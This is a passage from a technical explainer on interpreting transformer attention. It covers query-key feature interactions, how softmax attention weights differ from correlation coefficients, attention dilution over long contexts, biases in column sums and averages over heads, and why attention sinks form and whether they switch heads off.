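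Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found similar matches in other models with a method that needs no autoencoder. They wrote prompts that controlled one property, then compared how queries combine with keys that match them on that property and with keys that don't. The difference isolates a few directions in the queries and keys. In one task for Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, the prompt places nine objects in labelled boxes and asks which box holds one of them, such as the jam. Some heads find the right label by the object's place in the list, which takes two or three directions, and by its identity, which usually takes nine or ten.

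Lee and colleagues then exchanged those parts of the keys between the right box and a wrong one. Exchanging the place in the list or the identity moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random directions had a negligible effect. In a second task, where heads pick out the items of a requested category from a list, each of five categories needed just one direction. Exchanging these directions moved much of the attention but not all, so the heads must also match on something Lee and colleagues had not identified. Their method finds only properties that someone has thought to test, whereas an autoencoder's dictionary can find unexpected ones.

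### Matching on correctness

A query and a key can match on a property as abstract as being the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. When asked what year World War II ended, with options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B". The heads that contribute to this answer attend to the tokens of option B. In their scores, a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question pairs with a key feature for "correct answer". The constant term on the query side also pairs with "correct answer", so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even outside a quiz. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C.

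Earlier layers have already marked 1945 as the right option, and the heads attend to the marked option rather than computing the answer. Kamath and colleagues could trace the mark only partly, to features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the words in the question, because the autoencoder's errors obscured the rest.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that models can't answer multiple-choice questions only by marking the correct option's tokens. If the question comes after the options, the causal mask prevents the option tokens from attending to it, so no layer can mark the right option there. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8 per cent of a set of easy science questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6 per cent when the question came first. In three tests, each pairing a Llama model with a type of question, nearly the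 same attention heads contributed most to the answer in both orders.

The argument from the mask is sound and rules out "correct answer" marks as a general explanation. The overlap in heads is weaker evidence, because one head can pair many different features and may use one pair when the question comes first and another when it comes last. The post acknowledges that its analysis could not distinguish two mechanisms that use the same heads. Its experiments also covered only Llama models, so they don't contradict the result for Claude on a question-first prompt.

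Another experiment shows that two heads can treat the same pair of features in opposite ways. Given "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model recalls a banana's colour and compares it with the one stated. One group of heads, which they call concordance heads, scores "banana" highly from the position of "yellow", and another group, the discordance heads, does so from "red". The pair of yellow and banana raises the score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads.

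Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of the concordance and discordance heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. The eigenvalues of their query-key matrices tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads, as their opposite preferences would suggest. A large weight between "red" and "banana" in a discordance head can therefore mean that the two don't go together.

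### From scores to weights

Kamath and colleagues note that QK attributions are limited because they explain the score of one position at a time, while the attention weight also depends on the scores of all competing positions. A feature pair that adds 1 to every position's score may rank first in the list and still leave every weight unchanged. Researchers can compare the lists for different positions, including the negative terms, but they have to find the important differences by hand.

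Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work with the attention weight itself. They split the score into pieces according to which earlier part of the model wrote to the token's vector and which direction of the query-key matrix reads what it wrote. They then remove the pieces with the largest estimated effect on the weight, one by one, until the weight falls below a threshold. A piece counts only if it favours the chosen token over its competitors.

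The pieces they remove are often hard to describe. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each piece, and a judge model then tested whether the description fitted texts where the piece was strong better than it fitted random texts. By this lenient standard, 63 per cent of the pieces were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The clear examples about aunts and bananas are probably easier to interpret than the average piece.

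### The same head on other texts

Feature pairs from one prompt may explain only one of a head's uses. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which earlier work on narrow tasks had found to favour wrong answers. On ordinary web text, the head is mostly useful. Its query reflects the word that earlier layers are about to predict, and it matches the key of that word's previous occurrence. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this kind of suppression, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

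HeadVis, a tool built by Luger and colleagues, makes such checks easier by showing where a head attends most strongly across a broad collection of texts, along with the feature pairs behind that attention. Earlier work had studied one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On broad text, the head also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The feature pairs for years didn't reveal the head's full rule. Luger and colleagues had to test one year after another to find that it attends strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

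The multiple-choice head gave a different result. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Across classification tasks and dialogues, the head seems to pair content the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to repeat such content. The "correct answer" feature is almost at right angles to other features of this kind in the running representation, but the head's key projection brings them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head has one general behaviour, though they examined only a handful of examples and aren't fully convinced.

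The head that avoids a country's own cities was the hardest to interpret. Many of its strongest examples didn't clearly fit that description, and some had nothing to do with places. In a text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest feature pair was Ivory Coast on the query side and Zambia on the key side. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The attention map shows only that "Ivory" attends to "a", not the country information that they match on.

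## Can an attention weight be read like a correlation coefficient?

A correlation coefficient has a fixed meaning that an attention weight does not share, because softmax removes most of the properties the weight would need. An attention map still looks much like a correlation matrix, since both are drawn as heatmaps with a strong colour where two items go together, and some papers use the word "correlation" for what a head computes.

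### From correlation to dot product

Pearson's correlation coefficient compares two lists of numbers, such as the heights and shoe sizes of the same people. To calculate it, subtract each list's mean from its entries (statisticians call this centring), take the dot product of the results, and divide by their lengths as vectors:

r = (a − ā) · (b − b̄) / (|a − ā| |b − b̄|)

Here ā and b̄ are the means, so the correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the two centred vectors. A plain dot product equals r if both vectors are centred and have length 1.

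Queries and keys don't generally meet either condition. The query in the running example, (2, 0, 0, 0), has a mean of 0.5, so centring it gives (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Its correlation with the keys is 1 for tokens 1 and 2 and −0.33 for token 3. Tokens 1 and 2 also both had a cosine of 1, but their attention weights differ.

The −0.33 for token 3 doesn't mean much either. In a list of heights, each entry is one person's height, so it makes sense to average over them. The entries of a query are coordinates along axes that could have been chosen differently. If we rotate the query and all the keys by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two entries, the query becomes (√2, √2, 0, 0) and token 3's key becomes (−√2, √2, 0, 0). Every score stays the same, but the correlation changes from −0.33 to 0. The cosine stays at 0, so it is the better measure for a query and a key.

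| | Correlation | Cosine | Attention score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | any real number | 0 to 1, with each row summing to 1 |
| Negative values | lists vary in opposite directions | vectors point in opposing directions | query and key point in opposing directions | never occur |
| Same in both directions? | yes | yes | not in general | not in general |
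| Item with itself | 1 | 1 | any value, even the lowest in its row | any value from 0 to 1 |
| Depends on other items? | no | no | no, once the two token vectors are given | yes, on every visible token |
| Comparable across rows? | yes | yes | only after allowing for each query's length and baseline | only as shares of a row, allowing for the number of visible tokens |
| Tokens 1, 2 and 3 in the example | 1, 1, −0.33 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |

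### Weights record only the gaps between scores

Adding the same constant to every score in a row multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which then cancels. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 therefore give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states the consequence as a theorem: the differences between scores fully determine the weights. For any two tokens j and m in the same row,

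log(αᵢⱼ / αᵢₘ) = sᵢⱼ − sᵢₘ

In the example, log(0.665 / 0.245) = 1, which is the gap between the scores of tokens 1 and 2. The gaps between scores can be recovered from an attention map, but their absolute level cannot. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* recovers as much as the weights allow by subtracting a row's mean log weight from each log weight, which gives each score relative to the row's average. The result here is 1, 0 and −1, whether the original scores were 2, 1 and 0 or −8, −9 and −10.

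The part the weights leave out can be large. Some models add a learned constant vector, called a bias, to every key. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that this bias has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row. (With rotary position encoding, a bias added before the rotation does have an effect, because it is rotated by a different angle at each position.) If we add (3, 0, 0, 0) to every key in the running example, the scores rise to 5, 4 and 3. Token 3's key becomes (3, 2, 0, 0), so its cosine with the query rises from 0 to 0.83, but its weight is still 0.090. The shift in the section on similarity changed the weights only because it moved the query as well.

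Keys in trained models can have a large shared component of this kind. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) measured it over 5,000 images and found a ratio of about 0.5 in a trained image model and about 0.07 in a model with random weights. The shared component adds a different constant to each row, because each row has its own query. This constant is the baseline mentioned in the table, and it makes raw scores hard to compare across rows too. For example, a score of 3 could be the highest in one row and below average in another.

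### Opposition, irrelevance and forced winners

A correlation of −0.9 is as strong a relation as one of 0.9, but attention weights have no equivalent of a negative correlation. If token 3's key were (−2, 0, 0, 0), the opposite of the query, its score would be −2 and its weight 0.013. Its original key, which is at a right angle to the query, gets a weight of 0.016 if the query is twice as long. A weight of 0.01 or 0.02 can therefore belong to a token whose key points away from the query or to one whose key is unrelated to it. The head adds a little of the token's value in both cases and cannot subtract it when the key is opposed to the query.

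A head can still lower the probability of a word it attends to, as the GPT-2 head that suppresses "love" does. Its weight on "love" is large and positive, and the minus sign comes from the values and the output projection. Only redesigned attention mechanisms, which a later section covers, allow negative weights.

Because every row of attention weights sums to 1, a token can get a large weight even when no key matches the query well. If the scores are −8, −9 and −10, all three keys point away from the query, but token 1 still gets a weight of 0.665. In a correlation matrix, an item that is unrelated to the others can have a row that is close to zero everywhere except for its correlation with itself. An attention row can't show a lack of matches in this way, although many trained heads put the spare weight on an attention sink, usually the first token.

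Even a weight close to 1 doesn't prove that a token was the only good match. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simplified head with trainable values and scores but no queries or keys. Such a head can solve its task by spreading the weight evenly over several good values or by putting it all on one. They proved that, in an idealised form of training on a two-class problem, a head that starts with equal weights always ends up with all the weight on one value. A value with more weight improves faster, and a value that is better than the weighted average gains a higher score. Small initial advantages therefore grow, and the randomly initialised value that was best at the start ends up with all the weight.

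A real head has to use the same matrices for many texts, so the tokens it gives the most weight won't be this arbitrary. The result still suggests that some of the sharpness in attention maps comes from how softmax heads train rather than from what the task requires.

### Competition and dilution

*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* calls each row a "zero-sum competition among visible positions". If we add a fourth visible token to the running example with the same key as token 1, the exponentials total 18.50 instead of 11.11, and token 1's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.40. The query and token 1's key haven't changed, so any correlation or cosine between them would stay the same. The copy also gets 0.40, so the two tokens together hold 0.80, more than token 1 held alone. Similarly, a name that occurs five times in a document may have a modest weight at each occurrence and still hold most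 of the row's weight in total.

Irrelevant tokens also receive weight. *LaPA²* (2025), a method for controlling long generated texts, defines attention dilution as the decline in a fixed-length prefix's total weight as the text grows. If scores have the same distribution at every position, the prefix's expected share is its length divided by the length of the text. A 20-token instruction would get 10 per cent of the weight in a text of 200 tokens and 1 per cent in a text of 2,000.

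A token that stands out keeps its weight for longer. If it scores Δ higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, its weight is

α = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−Δ))

For a fixed gap, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows, this weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the gap has to grow with the logarithm of n to prevent that. With a gap of 5, the formula gives:

| Visible tokens | Weight | Multiple of an equal share | Gap needed for a weight of 0.5 |
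|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.600 | 60 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 129 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0146 | 146 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 148 | 11.5 |

The match is equally good in every row of the table. Among 10,000 tokens, a weight of 0.0146 is 146 times an equal share, though it looks negligible on a heatmap. Multiplying each weight by the number of visible tokens is a simple correction that works better than comparing raw weights from texts of different lengths.

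Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a small language model that they had trained to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. With 500 documents, the model named the right one for 95.8 per cent of a set of web search questions. With 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, it did so for 0.2 per cent. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the length of the output vector shrank by about 36 per cent. The layer was still adding to the running representation, but nearly all of what it added came from the wrong documents. That share depends on the values as well as the weights, but the right document's weight was also very small, at 0.0018 of the layer's attention with 10,000 documents.

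The right document's own scores also fell, so normalisation was not the only cause. In this model, a document's tokens attend only to that document, so their keys do not depend on the size of the collection. The query must therefore have changed, presumably because earlier layers had mixed more irrelevant material into it. Dilution in one layer can thus lower the scores in the next. Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a version that multiplies the scores by a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of documents, the correction that follows from the formula above. The right document's weight rose about tenfold, to 0.019, and accuracy rose to more than 16 per cent.

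### Column sums and averages over heads

To rank the tokens of a text, people often add up each column of the attention map, which gives the total weight a token receives. In a left-to-right model this favours early tokens, because more positions can see them. Early rows also have fewer tokens to share the weight, and the first row always gives its whole unit to token 1. The bias appears even if a head has no preferences and spreads every row evenly:

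| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum in the running example | 2.40 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Column sum if every row were even | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Running example, corrected | 1.49 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

For the last line, we multiply each weight by the number of tokens visible in its row, then divide each column's total by the number of rows in which that token is visible. An even map would then give 1 for every token. *Evict3R* (2025), a method for saving memory in models that reconstruct 3D scenes from video, also corrects for the number of keys in each row and for how long each token was available.

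Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, prove that column sums fall with position on average when queries and keys are random. H₂O, an earlier memory-saving method, uses these sums to choose which tokens a language model keeps. They found that it discarded a disproportionate number of the tokens after position 1,500 in one head of LLaMA2, on a text of 3,600 tokens. Gu and colleagues instead add up only the most recent rows, so every sum has the same number of terms.

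Averaging over heads causes a different problem, because the average may not match what any head does. If one head gives three tokens weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the average is 0.475, 0.05 and 0.475. The average shows attention split between two tokens, but each head puts most of its weight on one. Averaging can also hide a token that matters to only one head. For this reason, *SelKV* (2026), another memory-saving method, keeps a token if any head selects it, as long as there is room.

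The retrieval experiment shows how much information pooling the heads' scores can lose. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the layer's 16 heads gave the right document the highest score for 33 per cent of the questions. When Gollapudi and colleagues added up the scores of all 16 heads, the right document came first for only 6 per cent. The 33 per cent overstates how well single heads would work in practice, since someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which head to trust. With 10,000 documents, the single-head figure fell to 8 per cent.

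### What authors mean by "correlation"

In computer vision, "correlation" often means a dot product between the features at two places in an image. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Correlation Structures for Vision Transformers*, use it for the product of a query and a key, without centring the vectors or dividing by their lengths. They draw on a long tradition of comparing an image patch with all the others, or with the next video frame, to find repeated shapes or track motion. In that tradition, the pattern across neighbouring positions matters more than any single value. Their method detects such patterns by running small learned filters over the query-key products before softmax. Calling the scores correlations is reasonable, provided that readers don't expect a number between −1 and 1, but this usage doesn't extend to the attention weights.

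In *FourierFormer*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2022) use "correlation" in the ordinary statistical sense to describe how the entries of a vector vary together. For instance, the first and second entries of the keys may tend to rise together across tokens. This kind of correlation describes a whole set of vectors, not a pair of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues argue that dot-product attention misses such correlations because it corresponds to a Gaussian kernel that treats the entries as independent. A dot product does multiply each entry only by the matching entry of the other vector. But the usual remedy is to put a fixed matrix between the query and the key, and a head can absorb any such matrix into its learned query projection. Their alternative kernel improved results in language modelling and image classification, which shows that a different kernel can help, but not that missing correlations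 were the reason.

A third usage refers to statistics of the training text. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive formulas for the learned matrices of a simplified transformer early in training. By "attention weights" they mean the query-key matrix. One ingredient of their formulas measures how often token b directly follows token a:

B(a, b) = P(a) P(b | a) − P(a) / V

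Here P(a) is the frequency of a, P(b | a) is the probability that b comes next, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This resembles a covariance, which is a correlation before dividing by the spread of each variable. But a true covariance would subtract P(a) P(b), so common words score higher here than they would there. Another statistic is how often one token appears anywhere before another. It links "fish" with "pond" and "lake" in a collection of children's stories. The query-key matrix combines such statistics into a measure of how well one token predicts what follows another.

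The formulas fit well early in training. In a three-layer model without feed-forward networks, trained on those stories, the predicted and learned matrices had cosines above 0.99 throughout a slow training run and still above 0.7 at the end of a faster one. In Pythia-1.4B, a standard language model, Im and colleagues found strong agreement early in training in every layer but the first, after which the learned matrices gradually drifted from the predictions. This is good evidence that the query-key matrix starts out as a record of which words go together. But the attention weight between two words in a sentence also depends on the other words in that sentence and, in a fully trained model, on much that these statistics leave out.

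The most literal usage comes from physics. Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, trained small transformers on simulated snapshots of electrons on an 8 by 8 grid of sites. The task was to identify which of nine combinations of temperature and electron density a snapshot came from, and the model was right 83 per cent of the time. Versions with the attention switched off did worse, so the model made some use of relations between sites.

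To check whether attention maps reveal correlations, Zhang and von Delft first made artificial snapshots in which the right half repeated the columns of the left half in a different order, so every site had one perfectly correlated partner. In most of the maps, the largest weights fell on that partner, though some fell on unrelated sites. This directly supports reading the maps as correlations, in a case where the correlations were perfect and known in advance.

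On the electron data, the maps were diffuse and much harder to interpret. Their clearest feature was attention to nearby sites, which Zhang and von Delft had built into the model. They suggest that the diffuseness reflects correlations that involve many sites at once, but their formula offers a simpler explanation. As printed, it applies softmax, multiplies the resulting weights by a factor that falls with distance, and then applies softmax again. The numbers entering the second softmax all lie between 0 and 1, so no weight in a row can be more than e times another, and with 64 sites none can exceed about 0.04. The weights also can't be negative, so they cannot show that the spins of neighbouring electrons are negatively correlated, as they are at every temperature and density in the reference data.

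## Why does much of the weight fall on tokens that carry no content?

In Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, most attention heads give more than 80 per cent of their weight to the first token, only a marker that opens every text. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that draws this much weight regardless of content. Sinks take most of the weight in so many attention maps that anyone who reads weights as similarity or importance has to account for them first.

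### Where sinks occur and how large they are

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, coined the term "attention sink" while trying to run models on endless text. To save memory, they had Llama-2-13B keep only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. The meaning of those four tokens hardly mattered, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation of attention sinks to 2019, when Vig and Belinkov described "null attention" and Clark and colleagues found a similar "no-op" pattern in BERT.

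The usual measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They average the first column of each head's attention map over a text of 64 tokens and count the heads in which this average exceeds 0.3. A head that spread every row evenly would reach only 0.07, so the causal mask's bias towards early tokens cannot explain the result. These are the percentages of heads above the threshold:

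| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Sinks still appear in random text, where no token has a meaningful relation to any other. In three of the models, they disappear when the text is a single token repeated. Those models add no position vectors at the input, so every copy of the token has the same running representation and is equally suited to being a sink. GPT-2 does add position vectors, which presumably distinguish the first copy from the rest.

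Barbero and colleagues applied a stricter threshold of 0.8 to the Llama 3.1 models. The first token's weight exceeded it in 46 per cent of heads in the 8B model, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. The last figure is a share of heads, although their introduction describes it as almost 80 per cent of the attention. It implies that the first token's weight, averaged over all heads in the 405B model, is at least 0.62.

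The first token is the most common sink. In some models, full stops and line breaks also become sinks, and in image models a patch of the picture can be one.

Sinks also help explain why the shortest keys in some heads got the most attention, as described in the section on similarity. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B is much shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as most queries. The high score therefore reflects a real match in direction, but almost any query would produce it.

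### A head with nothing to add

Softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when no key matches the query well. The main explanation for the weight on tokens without content is that the head puts the spare weight on a token whose projected value is close to zero, where it changes the output least.

The running example shows why such a token helps. Tokens 2 and 3 have the values (2, 0) and (0, 3). If they were the only visible tokens, the head's output would have a length of at least 1.66 for any split of the weight, because positive weights cannot make these two vectors cancel. Suppose token 1 has a value of zero and a score of 6. The weights become 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002, and the output shrinks to (0.013, 0.007), so the head contributes almost nothing.

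Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. In the text they plotted, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head adds a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and very little when it isn't.

Other heads switch off for whole types of text. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, examined head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B. Nearly all its weight falls on the first token in Wikipedia articles, but is spread over many tokens in GitHub code. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's predictions got much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. This is stronger evidence than the maps alone, because it shows the head has little effect when its weight is on the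 sink.

### A task that cannot be solved without a sink

These cases don't show whether a softmax head needs a sink or only tends to learn one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a sink is necessary for a task modelled on heads like the apostrophe head.

Each text in the task begins with a marker, has one trigger token at a random later position, and otherwise contains ordinary tokens. Three entries of each token's vector record its type. The remaining entries hold random content, except in the marker, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but not the marker. At every other position, it must output zero. The model's overall error is its largest error at any position in any possible text.

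The theorem concerns a model with one softmax attention layer and one head. For any small numbers ε and δ, there is an error level η such that every model with an error of at most η satisfies

αᵢ₁ ≥ 1 − ε at every position i other than the trigger

in at least a share 1 − δ of texts. In other words, as the model approaches a perfect solution, its weight on the marker approaches 1 wherever it has to output nothing.

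The proof assumes the opposite, that an accurate model gives some ordinary token a weight of at least γ at a non-trigger position, and derives a contradiction. The output at that position must be nearly zero, but this alone doesn't limit any one token's value, because several tokens' contributions could cancel. However, the model must also be accurate on texts where the only visible tokens are the marker, the ordinary token and the token attending to it. Removing the other tokens can only raise the ordinary token's weight, and it leaves nothing to cancel that token's contribution. Its projected value therefore has length at most 4η/γ. With an error η of 0.001 and a weight γ of 0.1, this bound is 0.04.

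So a whole range of ordinary tokens must have values close to zero. Ran-Milo picks two tokens from that range that differ noticeably in just one entry of their content and, in separate texts, places each between the marker and the trigger. The correct averages at the trigger then differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But both tokens' values are almost zero, and so is the marker's, so nearly all of the output comes from the trigger's own value, which is the same vector in both texts. The outputs can therefore differ only in how much of that vector they contain. Since the content has at least two entries, Ran-Milo can always choose the entry in which the tokens differ so that the correct difference points partly in another direction. The model must then get at least one of the texts wrong.

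The model cannot suppress ordinary tokens by shrinking their values, because its output at the trigger depends on those values. It has to move the weight elsewhere, and the marker is the only token whose value is never needed for the output. After the trigger, the weight could also go to the trigger itself, but a separate step of the argument rules this out because the trigger's value is also too large. The argument works for any mechanism whose weights always total at least some fixed positive amount and in which adding a token never raises the weights of the others.

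The result is weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must put nearly all its weight on the marker at some non-trigger position, but the theorem doesn't identify the layer or position. As the proof stands, it also requires the error to be smaller than roughly ε raised to the power of the number of layers. For a weight of 0.9 (ε = 0.1) in a model with 32 layers, that limit is around 10⁻³², far smaller than the error of any trained model. Both theorems also leave out feed-forward networks and the running sum across layers.

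To show that normalisation is responsible, Ran-Milo gives a solution that uses no sink. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which keeps positive scores and turns negative ones into zero, and divides by the number of visible tokens other than the marker. The query-key matrix is chosen so that the score is

(1 if the current token is the trigger, otherwise 0) × (0 if the attended token is the marker, otherwise 1)

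At the trigger, every token except the marker gets an equal weight, which gives exactly the required average. Everywhere else, all the weights are zero, so the output is zero.

Trained models behaved as the theory predicts. On texts of 16 tokens, a single softmax head put almost all its weight on the marker at every non-trigger position, and this hardly varied across 1,000 texts. A ReLU head solved the task about as well while putting almost no weight on the marker. Ran-Milo also trained models with several heads and with the running sum restored. All the heads of a two-layer softmax model had sinks, but some heads of a four-layer model did not. None of the ReLU models had sinks.

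The single-layer theorem is solid, and it shows that sinks are not always a removable accident of training. How far it applies to language models depends on how many of their heads have to alternate between adding something and adding nothing. The apostrophe head and the code head suggest that some do. Gu and colleagues provide broader support, having found that language models of up to 1 billion parameters developed no sinks when they used sigmoid attention without normalising the weights.

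### Mixing, training and very large activations

Barbero and colleagues think that sinks protect a model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too alike to be useful. Weight on a sink slows this down. When they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the opening marker. But removing the marker can damage the model. In small models that they had always trained with a marker in first place, removing it eliminated the sink and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread in Gemma may therefore be partly a result of such damage.

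Their account also predicts more sinks in models trained on longer texts. Models of about 120 million parameters had almost none when trained on texts of 128 tokens and many when trained on longer ones. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are hard to reconcile with this account, from 7-billion-parameter models trained with different positions counting towards the loss. When positions 1 to 4,096 counted, sinks appeared in 46 per cent of heads. The share fell to 13 per cent, at the same perplexity, when only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted, and to 1.2 per cent when only positions 2,048 to 4,096 did. If sinks mainly prevented too much mixing over long texts, they should have survived these changes. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads to predict from nearby words, by keeping weight off distant ones.

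Training dynamics explain how a sink grows once it has begun to form. Guo and colleagues studied a one-layer model on a task in which the head helps after certain letters and hinders after all others. When the head hinders, training shifts weight towards the token whose value does the least harm. The extra weight magnifies any harm that value still does, so training shrinks the value further. In a simplified version of the model, the sink's lead in score grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time. The theory also allows stable solutions without a large sink, so it is a better explanation of how sinks grow than of why they would be inevitable. In OLMo-7B, a language model with published training checkpoints, the weight on the first token and the full stop in layer 24 rose above 0.9 early in training, and their values later shrank well below those of other tokens.

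Sinks also tend to occur on tokens whose running representations contain a few very large entries, often thousands of times the usual size. Sun and colleagues traced these entries to one or two early feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models. More than 98 per cent of the tokens in each model's vocabulary develop such entries when placed first. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This transformation steers almost any token towards a direction that the feed-forward block amplifies.

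Layer normalisation then makes these tokens' vectors nearly identical. For example, (1000, 3) and (1000, −5) have a cosine of 0.99997, so they are almost the same after rescaling. The tokens' keys are nearly identical too, which gives attention heads a stable target for unused weight.

The link can be broken, however. Sun and colleagues trained versions of their model with different kinds of normalisation:

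| Normalisation | Heads with sinks | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| After each block, and on queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| Each entry squashed separately | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

The largest activation fell by a factor of up to 40 while the sinks remained. Conversely, in the model whose loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation rose to 38,470 even as most of the sinks disappeared. Sinks can form through very large activations, but also in other ways.

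### How to tell whether a sink switches a head off

A head whose attention map has a bright column at the sink may still be doing something. If the sink's value vector is large, the head adds much the same vector at every position, which may be useful. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call this a broadcast and show how to distinguish it from a null operation, where the head does nothing.

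They first compare the length of the sink's value with that of other tokens' values. If a sink has a weight of at least 1 − ε, the head's output is at most δ long, and no value is longer than V, then the sink's projected value ṽ must satisfy

|ṽ| ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If a sink takes 95 per cent of the weight and the other tokens' value vectors have length at most 3, the head's output can have length at most 0.1 only if the sink's value vector is no longer than about 0.26. If the sink's value vector is longer than that, the head is adding an output larger than 0.1.

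A second check is to compare the vectors that the head adds at all positions. In a broadcast, nearly all of them are multiples of one vector, so the matrix they form has a stable rank (a measure of how many independent directions it uses) close to 1. The main sign of a null operation is a short value vector.

The most direct test changes the sink's value while leaving the weights alone. Fesser and colleagues trained a one-head model to leave some tokens unchanged and erase the others. For the tokens it had to leave unchanged, it put 99.3 per cent of its weight on a sink whose projected value was 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. They then intervened:

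| Change | Task error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Remove the sink and rescale the other weights | 0.144 |

The weight on the sink matters, because replacing the sink's value with an ordinary one ruins the output. Deleting the sink's value, however, would not make the output worse.

Both types occur in DINOv2-G, a large image model. In its early and middle layers, many sinks have value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, and zeroing them changes little. In deeper layers, other sinks have value vectors of normal length, and zeroing them changes the model's representations substantially. Replacing one of these vectors with the sink value from a different image has a much smaller effect than zeroing it, so even these broadcasts seem to carry mostly a fixed vector rather than information about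 the image.

Fesser and colleagues tested image models and toy tasks, so the balance between null operations and broadcasts is less certain in language models. The short value vectors at sinks in LLaMA3-8B and the apostrophe head both suggest null operations, but averaging over heads could hide some broadcasts.

### Reading a map that contains a sink

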